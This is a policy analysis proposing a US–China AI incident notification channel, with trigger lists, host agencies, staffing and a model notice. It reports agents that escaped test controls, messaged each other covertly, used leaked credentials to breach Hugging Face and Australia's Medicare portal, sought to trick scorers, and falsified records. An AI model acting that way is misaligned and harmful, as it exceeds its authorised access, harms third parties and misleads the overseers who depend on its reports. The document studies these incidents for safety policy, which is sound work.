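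Governments have some reason to fear that reporting an incident will hurt them. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* recounts that China initially worried that disclosing the SARS outbreak would damage its economy and foreign trade. The current International Health Regulations were supposed to protect countries that reported promptly from excessive restrictions. But after delays in reporting the first COVID-19 cases in Wuhan, 96 countries had imposed some kind of border measure by 3 April 2020, *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* reports. Another government could reasonably conclude that the rules would not protect it either.

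A notice could expose an AI company to demands to stop testing, loss of customers abroad and new restrictions on chips or software. Neither government can credibly promise to ignore what it learns from a notice, but the two could at least agree not to treat sending one as an admission of liability.

*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* attributes a delay of several weeks in the global response to slow local reporting in Wuhan. A company could delay an AI notice in the same way. The deadline in the health regulations does little to prevent this because it starts only when the assessment ends. A country has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify, so it can take three days and still be on time. OpenAI's agents spent about that long inside Hugging Face's production systems. An AI deadline should start at the first reasonable suspicion, even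 if only the company's security staff have it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best incident for testing a trigger, because OpenAI and outside investigators have both published detailed accounts. It began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model took part. The research model, which was trained to be persistent, did most of the damage.

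OpenAI traces the first signs to May, when agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant only for distributing software packages. By 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

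On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and brought it down. Staff then discovered how much control the agents had gained, took the service offline and tightened its rules. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

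The attack itself developed over the following week:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in new test runs reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face login credentials and shares them with the others |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories |
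| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

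The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from its own timeline, as summarised by Dubach, a personal blog. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the agents. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it blamed an autonomous AI agent and had already contacted law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

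Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

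The investigators also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' records they evaluated. A government that relied on such records to explain an accident could pass on false information without knowing it. But the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's separate report.

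### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the channel had already been running, and OpenAI had been required to report to the US government. The choice of trigger would have affected whether Washington notified Beijing and when it first did so.

| Trigger | When the condition was first met | When OpenAI had good evidence of it | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|---|
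| Serious harm | Arguably never | Not applicable | Probably none |
| Effects across the border | In a small way on 13 May; clearly on 11 July | 20 July for the main attack | 20 or 21 July |
| Escape from controls | 26 May | In part around 26 May; clearly by 5 July | From late May to early July |
| Likely to look like an attack | 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July |

The harm trigger probably would not have covered this attack. The agents took credentials, code and some internal data, which makes this an AI incident under the OECD's broad definition. But they injured nobody and shut down no essential service, so an official could easily have decided that the harm was not serious. Chan's example of a disabled hospital would have qualified.

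The border trigger technically applied as early as 13 May, when an agent used someone else's exposed credential to search for a file on Hugging Face. Hardly anyone would have wanted an urgent notice about that. The main attack clearly qualified from 11 July, but OpenAI did not discover its own role until nine days later. A notice sent within 24 hours of that discovery would have reached Beijing at about the time of OpenAI's public announcement, and perhaps after the company had told the victim directly.

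The trigger based on mistaken attacks describes the danger better but has the same delay. Chinese investigators would have known of a sophisticated intrusion by 13 July but received no American explanation until 20 July. In a tense week, that would have been plenty of time for them to blame an American intelligence agency.

Only the behaviour trigger could have produced a notice before the attack. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But the staff who saw part of this on 27 June thought the test could continue, and a notice under this trigger would have depended on their recognising the behaviour as dangerous.

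A Chinese inquiry might have been quicker than any American notice. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's package service. If Beijing had sent that name through the channel on 14 July, Washington would have known which company to call. The channel should therefore let the victim's government start the exchange, as the 1971 agreement did for unexplained missile warnings. An inquiry would reveal that Beijing had found the intrusion, but in this case the victim announced it two days later anyway.

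### A laboratory, a pathogen and a drone

If OpenAI had fixed the problem for good after the events up to 5 July, the incident would have been a near miss inside a laboratory. Nobody outside would have suffered serious harm, and Beijing would have seen nothing it could mistake for an attack. The OECD would class the escape as a hazard. Only the behaviour trigger would clearly require a notice, which would tell Beijing that an unreleased American model could defeat its maker's controls. The notice might also point Beijing to a flaw in software that companies around the world use. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on 6 July, and Washington would not want Chinese intelligence to learn the details before the developer had repaired it.

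AI-enabled biological misuse has almost the reverse pattern. Suppose a small group in the United States uses a chatbot to help it make a dangerous virus. The chatbot did what its users asked, so a rule about unauthorised behaviour would not cover the case. A rule about harm would not require a notice until people fell ill. By then the health regulations would already require one, because they apply to outbreaks from any source. However, the regulations work less smoothly in such cases. Focal points told Anema and colleagues that the four questions were harder to apply to bioterrorism, and only a third of those surveyed had access to information about such attacks.

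The AI channel would add something only before the outbreak, when a company or the police discover what the group is doing. Karson and Koh include misuse by non-state actors among the shared risks, and it was Bessent's main concern in May. Such misuse needs its own entry on the trigger list because none of the general tests catches it early enough.

Whether a military malfunction should trigger a notice depends almost entirely on how it looks to the other side. Suppose a stray American naval drone, similar to the one in Ruhl's scenario, flies straight at a Chinese destroyer and then falls into the water. It has harmed nobody and crossed no border, but the Chinese captain may have had a minute to decide whether to shoot. A trigger covering incidents that could be mistaken for attacks would include this case, while a general duty to report unexpected behaviour would require the navy to disclose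 many faults that no outsider had seen. Godek and Elmgren would sensibly send such notices over adapted defence channels, but those channels need a trigger as well.

### A draft trigger list

The structure of the health regulations suits these cases better than a single definition. Washington and Beijing could agree on a short list of events that always require a notice, a few questions to decide whether any other event requires one, and a way for either side to ask about an unexplained event. A first draft might look like this.

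**Notify at once, however small the damage appears:**

1. An AI system acting outside its operators' authorisation has altered, disrupted or taken private data from a computer system belonging to the other country's government, companies or citizens.
2. A military system that uses AI has malfunctioned where the other country's forces could detect it and take it for a hostile act.
3. There is credible evidence that a non-state group has used an AI model to make real progress towards a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

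**Notify within 24 hours of the first suspicion if at least two answers are yes:**

1. Has the system got around a control that was meant to confine it?
2. Has it reached systems outside its operator's network, or could it still do so?
3. Could it kill people or stop an essential service?
4. Would a government that saw only the effects have reason to suspect another state?

Each government should ask the other at once about any unexplained intrusion or other dangerous event that seems to involve an AI system from the other country.

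The first item has no threshold for seriousness, so it covers the hospital case without an argument about what counts as a national security event. It depends on who owns the damaged system rather than where the server is, which resolves the Singapore problem. The four questions would also have triggered a notice in late May, after OpenAI's agents had got around a control and reached the internet.

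On 8 July alone, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. If even a few agents in each experiment stray onto the internet, the questions will give early warning but also produce many notices about events that come to nothing. The first item on the list would also trigger notices about minor events. On 26 May agents used exposed credentials to create a new repository on Hugging Face, and the list would have treated this as urgent. The two offices could move such cases into a monthly summary once they had agreed what counted as minor. The summary would also supply the routine traffic needed to keep the line in working order.

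The list would still miss some real warnings. After OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, its staff could have answered yes to the question about controls and no to the other three. Washington would then have had no duty to send a notice. Three days later, agents in new test runs reached the internet again. Requiring only one yes would fix this case but produce many more trivial notices.

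Incidents that begin in third countries are another gap. If someone in Brazil downloads an American model and it attacks a Chinese bank, the operator is neither American nor Chinese. Beijing could still send an inquiry, but Washington might know nothing useful. A rule like the one for health risks abroad would require either government to pass on what it learned, though intelligence agencies would resist if the warning revealed how they got the information.

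The biological entry depends on words such as "credible" and "real progress", which a cautious police force could interpret narrowly while still looking for suspects. The list also leaves out deliberate state espionage using AI and slow harms, such as a medical chatbot that gives slightly worse advice each month.

The list's most worrying omission may be military near misses that the other government cannot detect. It would not have required a notice when the American analyst's chatbot wrongly reported nuclear parts on a Chinese cargo ship, because the chatbot had not escaped any control and Beijing could not have detected the mistake before troops boarded. Negotiators could add an entry for AI errors that bring armed forces close to action, but neither government is likely to tell the other how close its forces came.

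## Who would report, staff and answer

A trigger works only if someone who knows about an incident tells someone who can send a notice. In the hospital case, the warning starts with a security engineer at the American company and must pass through officials of both governments to reach a network engineer in China. The table shows each step, with illustrative target times for an urgent case.

| Step | Who could do it | Target | What could go wrong |
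|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | The company's security staff, or the victim's | None; it depends on monitoring | Nobody looks at the agent's logs |
| Tell the government | A company duty officer | 1 hour from first suspicion | Lawyers want a full explanation first, or the message goes to the wrong address |
| Assess it | Government specialists in AI and networks | 2 hours | The company holds back logs, or officials look only at the damage so far |
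| Authorise a notice | A duty officer with standing permission | 30 minutes | Several agencies want to clear the text |
| Send and acknowledge | Duty officers at both ends | 15 minutes | The other desk is empty or has orders not to answer |
| Translate and assess | The receiving office | 1 hour | A translator garbles a technical detail, or specialists suspect a trick |
| Warn the victim | The receiving country's cyber-response team | 1 hour | Officials wait for political approval |

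The targets after detection total five hours and 45 minutes, so the hospital could block the agent on the day the company first suspected a problem. That is ambitious but possible if the first notice contains only a few facts.

The US government would most easily lose a day getting a notice authorised. The State Department might worry about how Beijing will react, the intelligence agencies about what the notice reveals, and the company about its customers. Standing permission could cover a first notice that identifies the system as American and explains how to block it. Anything more detailed could go through normal clearance afterwards.

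Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so one side will nearly always be outside office hours. A notice sent from Washington at five in the afternoon will reach Beijing at five or six the next morning.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slow the first steps can be. On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

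OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Still, an Australian engineer who found traces of this activity in June could reasonably have thought that a foreign government was preparing a larger attack.

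OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, which was mid-morning on 9 September in San Francisco. The email went to the agency's inbox for security tips from the public.

The government then added to the delay. Staff saw the email on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and began checking the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on Saturday 19 September. The agency had not involved Australia's AI Safety Institute by that afternoon, when a minister's aide asked whether it had.

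| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | About 36 hours |
| First reading to taking the portal offline | Just over 4 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

A fast line between capitals cannot make up for slow domestic reporting. The call to the prime minister's office came 92 days after the breach, and no one in government had received anything about it for the first 83. An instant line between Washington and Canberra would not have shortened those 83 days unless OpenAI had told Washington first. A staffed contact point in Canberra would have saved the 36 hours and perhaps the weekend.

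A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29-day delay after OpenAI recorded the breach, but not the 54-day delay before that, which was a failure of monitoring. In the Hugging Face attack, too, discovery took longer than reporting. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role, then told the victim the same day. Companies can evidently report quickly once the damage is obvious and somebody is already looking for the culprit. It is much easier to put off reporting a quiet intrusion that does little harm, although it may look just as hostile to the government that finds it.

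Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements, according to an ABC story cited by The Insider, a Russian news site. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

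The emails also show that a company's plans to publish can conflict with a government's wishes, a problem that would be worse between rivals. On 18 September a ministerial aide noticed that OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The agency's security chief wanted the company to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. If OpenAI announced an intrusion into a Chinese hospital before the US government sent its notice, Chinese officials would learn about it from a press release and might conclude that American officials had hoped to keep it quiet. The company should tell its government before it tells the public, and officials should send the notice within hours so that publication is not delayed long.

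### What companies have to report

According to The Insider, government sources at first thought it unlikely that OpenAI had breached Australian law. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that reporting such breaches was voluntary. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

The main American and Chinese rules differ in who has to report and how fast.

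| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers of advanced AI models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a public-safety authority, if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of advanced AI models | New York State | 72 hours |
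| Federal cyber-incident law of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure that suffer an attack | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours, through a CISA rule |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six technology companies that signed it | No legally binding recipient | No enforceable deadline |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators in China | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities, depending on the operator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators, once an incident is serious enough |

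California's law is the closest to what an incident channel needs, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's own controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and the agent got past Australia's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI, so the law probably did not require a report. The hospital case might not be covered either, unless patients came to harm.

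Even when the California rule applies, 15 days is far too long for an alert. If OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face incident within 15 days of discovering its role, it could have filed as late as 4 August, two weeks after its own public announcement. The report would have gone to state officials, who are allowed but not required to pass such reports to the federal government. A channel with Beijing needs a rule requiring them to do so quickly.

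The federal law puts the duty to report on the victim of an attack, which is the wrong party for a US–China notification channel. An American hospital that is attacked may have to tell CISA, but the law places no matching duty on a company whose AI agent attacks a hospital abroad. The Associated Press reported that the accord signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary and deals with internal controls and outside auditors.

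China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules also focus on the network that suffers the damage. A large Chinese hospital group would probably have to report a serious intrusion within hours, and the authorities would then pass the most serious cases to Beijing within another hour. It is less clear whether a Chinese AI company would have to report that its agent had hacked into an American hospital if the company's own network was working normally. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require companies to report to the authorities, but that requirement concerns illegal content.

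In the hospital case, Chinese officials could know about the damage by evening while American officials still knew nothing. The first message through the channel would probably be a Chinese inquiry. To answer it, American officials would have to work out whose agent was using certain server addresses, possibly by calling several AI companies at night.

This also affects whether the governments should wait for better domestic rules before building a channel. In his VOA interview, Triolo put company reporting first. In their proposal for a technical line, Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they would build the channel now because waiting could take too long. They are right because an inquiry from the victim's government can work before companies have any duty to report. But without such a duty, the governments will mostly use the channel to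 ask about damage that has already happened.

On 10 November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks such incidents. Under one recommendation, the government would consider mandatory reporting with a deadline, including for misaligned behaviour that is not a cyberattack. Under another, it would explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the existing limits on how agencies may use information about cyberattacks. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose large penalties.

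The review also suggests considering a new offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such an offence could work against the protections. An engineer who suspects an escape is more likely to call at once if the call cannot become evidence against the company, but a government that promises this may shield a reckless company. A government could reconcile the offence with the protections by protecting the contents of a first report made promptly, leaving prosecutors free to use evidence they find elsewhere, and punishing late reporting separately.

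As a smaller first step, Washington could build on the agreements that its AI testing centre, CAISI, already has with major American companies to examine models before release. CAISI could ask the companies to add a promise to call a government number within an hour of suspecting that an AI agent had entered someone else's system. A promise is weaker than a law, but CAISI and the companies could agree on it in weeks. It would also give officials a list of people to call when Beijing asks a question.

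### Possible hosts in Washington

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, said one of the "real questions" was "who sits at each end". The ratings below are judgements based on each office's public role, since neither government has published a comparison.

| American office | Expertise | Authority | Hours | Ties to intelligence services |
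|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's risk reduction centre | Strong on notices, weak on AI | Can speak to foreign governments; none over companies | Round the clock | Indirect |
| CAISI | Strong on AI models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Probably office hours | Works with security agencies on testing |
| CISA | Strong on intrusions, weaker on AI models | Can warn American network operators | Round the clock | Shares threat information with them |
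| National Security Council | Few technical staff | Can coordinate agencies and reach the president | Round the clock, through the Situation Room | Close |
| Treasury | Weak on AI | Leads the talks; controls sanctions | Probably office hours for this work | Has its own intelligence office |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | Potentially high | Unclear | Very close |

The State Department's centre is best placed to staff the channel. Its staff already send and acknowledge formatted messages at any hour, and Beijing would be dealing with diplomats. Elmgren and Koh add that the department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to handle AI models with advanced hacking skills. But a diplomat on the night shift could hardly judge whether an AI agent was still active, so the centre would need specialists on call.

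CAISI is the obvious place to find staff, because it is the US government's main contact with the AI companies. Elmgren and Koh suggest a joint office with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. They model this on the existing nuclear centre, which has a State Department director and a senior military officer, usually from the Air Force, as deputy.

Beijing may also dislike CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to advanced chips, and because it has published assessments of weaknesses in Chinese models. These are reasons for the State Department's desk to send the notices, with CAISI's engineers supporting it, and for those engineers to stay out of export-control decisions that might draw on what a notice contains.

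CISA would be the strongest alternative if every incident were a network intrusion. It can get a warning to a hospital or power company, which would be valuable when a Chinese AI agent harms an American organization. It would be less help with a biological virus developed with AI assistance, or a model that had escaped its controls inside a laboratory. Whichever agency runs the desk, CISA should receive every incoming notice that concerns an American network.

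The National Security Council is better suited to authorising difficult notices than to staffing a line. Its officials can settle a dispute between the State Department and an intelligence agency, or wake the president, but its small policy staff shouldn't handle overnight work such as translating server addresses.

The Treasury has led the negotiations, and Bessent knows his Chinese counterparts well, so there is good reason to let him finish the agreement. The case for having his department run the channel is weaker because the Treasury also imposes sanctions, and a notice about a Chinese company's mistake could reach the people who might punish the company for it.

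The Super Intelligence Force is the newest candidate and may have the president's attention. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force could press American companies to report incidents, but it would be poorly suited to receive notices from Beijing, because Chinese officials would assume that anything they sent to Clayton's staff went to US intelligence agencies.

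### Possible hosts in Beijing

| Chinese office | Expertise | Authority | Hours | Ties to intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Weak on AI | Can speak to foreign governments | Duty staff, but slow in past crises | Indirect |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Strong on AI rules and networks | Regulates AI companies; close to the leadership | Unclear for foreign contacts | Close to security bodies |
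| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Strong on telecoms and software | Regulates much of the industry | Unclear for foreign contacts | Handles vulnerability reports of interest to them |
| National emergency response team (CNCERT) | Strong on intrusions | Coordinates responses; little political power | Round the clock | Works within the state's cybersecurity system |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Strong, through its member institutes | None over companies | Probably office hours | Few formal ties |

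China's Foreign Ministry is the natural partner for the State Department. Sun Xiaobo, who directs its arms-control department and coordinates its AI work, co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain, according to Elmgren and Koh. But the ministry lacks technical expertise, and its officials probably have little freedom to reply to Washington without instructions.

Elmgren and Koh also consider making the CAC the lead host, because it has the expertise and can give orders to AI companies. The CAC operates under two names, one as a Communist Party organ and the other as a state body, and they would have it take part as the state body. American officials could then defend the arrangement more easily in Congress, though the same people would presumably read the messages under either name.

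CNCERT would be a better first point of contact than the CAC's own regulators. It is China's national team for responding to cyberattacks, and its engineers are used to receiving technical reports from foreign teams and passing warnings to network operators. American officials would not see it as neutral, because it has publicly accused the United States of hacking Chinese organisations. But its staff would know how to act on a list of server addresses, even overnight, provided the CAC had given permission in advance.

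The industry ministry supervises telecoms companies and handles reports of software vulnerabilities, so it would be useful when a flaw affects many firms. It would be less useful for ordinary alerts, and giving a second regulator equal authority over the channel could slow the reply, so the CAC could copy the ministry in on alerts instead.

The association brings together leading Chinese research institutes and represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Its researchers could explain how a model failed, and American specialists might talk to them more freely than to a regulator. But the association cannot order a company to stop an agent or open its logs, so it belongs in the review after an incident.

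The most workable pairing is therefore the State Department's centre, with CAISI on call, and CNCERT, backed by the CAC's authority. China's Foreign Ministry would receive a copy of every notice. Decades of exchanges between American diplomats and the Russian military show that the two sides do not need to use the same kind of agency. The ministry could object that technical staff would be conducting diplomacy, but limiting the desks to notices, questions and defensive advice should address most of that objection.

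Intelligence services would see the notices whichever agency hosted the channel. American and Chinese officials would share a serious warning with their own cyber defenders, some of whom work in or near intelligence agencies. Australia did this in the Medicare case, when Services Australia turned to the Signals Directorate for help. A sender should write each notice on the assumption that the other country's intelligence services will read all of it.

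### An illustrative staffing plan

A permanently staffed desk is more expensive than it sounds. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them after leave and training. One chair therefore takes slightly more than five people, or six if the office is to cope with illness. In VOA's interview, Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff. They don't all have to sit at the desk overnight, however. A minimum office at either end might look like this:

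| Role | People | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officers | 6 | One always at the desk; able to read the other country's language, acknowledge notices and send a basic one without further approval |
| Specialists in AI and network security | 4 | One always on call, able to join within 30 minutes |
| Company liaison officers | 2 | Keep and test a list of night contacts at AI companies; one always on call |
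| Director and deputy | 2 | One always reachable to approve sensitive notices or wake a senior official |

That makes 14 people. The six duty officers in Washington could come from the State Department's existing round-the-clock staff, if enough of them read Chinese or the department trained them to, leaving eight new posts. CNCERT could save money the same way. Using an on-call translator in place of some of the language training would be cheaper, but would add delay when speed matters most.

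Each office also needs deadlines for answering. The duty officer should acknowledge a notice within 15 minutes, even if only to confirm that the text is readable. Within six hours, the office should tell the sender whether it has found the affected system, whether the problem is continuing and what else it needs to know. "We have not found it yet" would count as an answer. Six hours is a guess, and the first few exercises would show whether it is realistic.

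The plan has too few people in several roles. One duty officer might manage a single runaway agent, but a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could hit dozens of victims at once. Four specialists cannot know every company's models, so they would often have to bring an engineer from the company onto the call. The two people who share the job of approving sensitive notices will sometimes both be unavailable.

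The liaison officers are easy to cut from a budget, but losing them would damage the line more than any other cut. Suppose Beijing sends the hospital's logs at 3 a.m. Washington time, and the State Department acknowledges them within five minutes. If the department's only contact at the company is a press office that opens at nine, the agent has another six hours in the hospital's systems.

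## What a notice should contain and what it gives away

Once a duty officer has reached the right engineer, the two have to decide what to tell Beijing. Almost any fact that would help the Chinese hospital stop the agent would also reveal something about an American company's model, safeguards or monitoring.

Karson and Koh suggest basing a shared form on the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database, and CSET's AI Harm Framework (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University). All three are better suited to comparing past incidents than to warning about an ongoing one.

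### A model notice

The notice below is fictional and describes the hospital case. Suppose the company first suspected a problem at 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and everyone met the illustrative reporting targets. The State Department's desk could then send a first alert at 21:45, which is 16:45 in Washington in winter and 05:45 the next morning in Beijing.

> **First alert, sent 21:45 UTC, 9 March.** An AI agent run by an American company is acting without its operator's permission on computers in China.
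>
> 1. **Time:** The earliest known activity on Chinese systems was at 11:30 UTC, 9 March.
> 2. **Affected systems:** Booking servers of one hospital group in Chengdu
> 3. **Observable signs:** Logins to staff accounts from the two server addresses attached to this alert; copied password files; booking database offline
> 4. **Activity continuing:** Yes, from one of the two addresses as of 21:20 UTC
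> 5. **Containment:** The company has stopped every copy of the agent on its own computers. At least one copy is still running on a rented server elsewhere.
> 6. **Help requested:** Block both addresses, change all staff passwords and keep the logs. Reply if the agent appears from a third address.
> 7. **Confidence:** High that this agent made the logins; moderate that it has reached no other Chinese organisation
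> 8. **Next update:** By 01:45 UTC, 10 March, or at once if the agent reaches another network

| Field | Use to the Chinese side | What it reveals about the American side |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Engineers know which logs to read and which backups are safe | The agent ran for about ten hours before the warning, a clue to how well the company monitors it |
| Affected systems | Officials can find the victim and warn similar hospitals | How closely the company can trace its agent, or how much American intelligence can see of Chinese networks |
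| Observable signs | Engineers can search for the agent and block it | What the agent can do unaided, and which outside servers it can use |
| Activity continuing | The hospital can choose between disconnecting its systems and starting repairs | Whether the company can still watch an agent it no longer controls |
| Containment | Officials can judge how much they must do themselves | Which safeguard failed, in this case the one that should have kept the agent off rented servers |
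| Help requested | Staff know what to do first | What the American side cannot do alone |
| Confidence | Officials know which statements to check | How complete the company's logs are |
| Next update | The office can plan its shifts | How fast American investigators work |

The observable signs are the most useful part of the notice and give away among the least, because the hospital's engineers could eventually find most of them in their own logs. The containment line is more sensitive. The hospital needs to know that a copy of the agent is still running, but not how it escaped, because a hostile reader could use that explanation to help another American model escape.

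The line on affected systems could also expose American surveillance. American intelligence agencies might know about the hospital's trouble because they were already reading its traffic. If the notice mentioned a server that the agent had never touched, Chinese investigators would start looking for whoever had accessed it. The desk should therefore include only facts from the company's own records or from public reports.

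The notice also leaves out the names of the company and the model. Neither name would help the hospital that night, and Beijing would probably learn the company's name within days anyway, as it would have after the Hugging Face attack.

### Gathering intelligence through the channel

A rival would learn little from a single notice if the company was about to publish an account of the incident. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, for example, is far more revealing than a notice's eight short fields. A rival could learn more from a series of notices. With ten, an analyst could compare the delay before each warning and estimate how long an American agent can misbehave undetected. If the agents in the spring notices relied on exposed passwords and those in the autumn notices found their own ways to break in, the analyst could also guess that a stronger model was in testing.

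Near misses are especially revealing because companies may never publish them. Beijing could have learned from a notice in late June 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken control of a service inside the company. The public did not hear of the attack on Hugging Face until more than three weeks later.

Follow-up questions let the receiving side choose what it learns. Chinese officials might ask how many copies of the agent were running, what software flaw it used and how it got past the company's controls. The first two answers could help an engineer protect the hospital, but they could also help an intelligence officer estimate the company's computing power or find a new way into American networks. The third question has much less to do with the hospital. A reasonable test is whether the answer would change what the victim does in the next day, though spies will also ask some questions that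 pass it.

A government could also send false or trivial alerts to see how the other side responds. Suppose Beijing reports a suspicious login at 3 a.m. Washington time on Christmas Day. Beijing would learn whether a specialist was on call and how long Washington took to reach the right company. After a few such alerts, it might know which companies had the weakest overnight staffing. Beijing could also list ten server addresses and ask whether an American AI agent is using them. If the Americans deny nine within an hour and don't answer about the tenth, Chinese analysts may suspect that the tenth belongs to an intelligence agency.

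Standard timing would make these tricks less informative. The American desk could acknowledge every message exactly ten minutes after it arrived, and send all its answers about a list of addresses together at the six-hour deadline. But a real victim would then wait hours for answers that were ready much sooner. False alerts can also hurt the government that sends them. If Beijing sent several, American staff might be slow to react when a Chinese hospital really was under attack.

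The victim's government also gives away information. If Beijing asks about the intrusion before Washington reports it, the inquiry shows which of the agent's actions Chinese engineers have noticed and which they may have missed. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, describes a similar danger in building a shared American database of software flaws and intrusions. Foreign governments that got into the database could learn which of their operations American defenders were tracking. In the hospital case, an American intelligence team might be in the same network for its own reasons. A Chinese inquiry that listed only the AI agent's addresses would suggest to the team that its own presence had gone unnoticed.

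An inquiry, however, can be much shorter than a notice. One server address and a time might be enough to identify the company. After the Hugging Face attack, the network name of OpenAI's package service probably would have been enough. But many customers can share a rented server or use it in turn, so a single clue may lead to the wrong company.

### China's rule on software flaws

The closest real example of a safety report that may also help spies is a Chinese rule on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers can exploit. In July 2021 the CAC, the Ministry of Public Security and the industry ministry issued regulations requiring companies doing business in China to report flaws in their own products, or in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The rule took effect that September, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal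 guide, still describes the deadline as current law. Two days is often too short to repair a flaw, so the ministry can hold details that would help someone break into computers around the world.

Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry has to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT, the national response team. CNCERT then shares them with partner organisations through its own database. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. In an interview with The World (2024), Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database.

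This is awkward for an AI channel, because CNCERT is otherwise the best first contact on the Chinese side. Choosing another host would not help much. The CAC helped write the rule and coordinates its supervision (Duan and Xie 2021), and the foreign ministry would have to pass technical notices to one of these offices.

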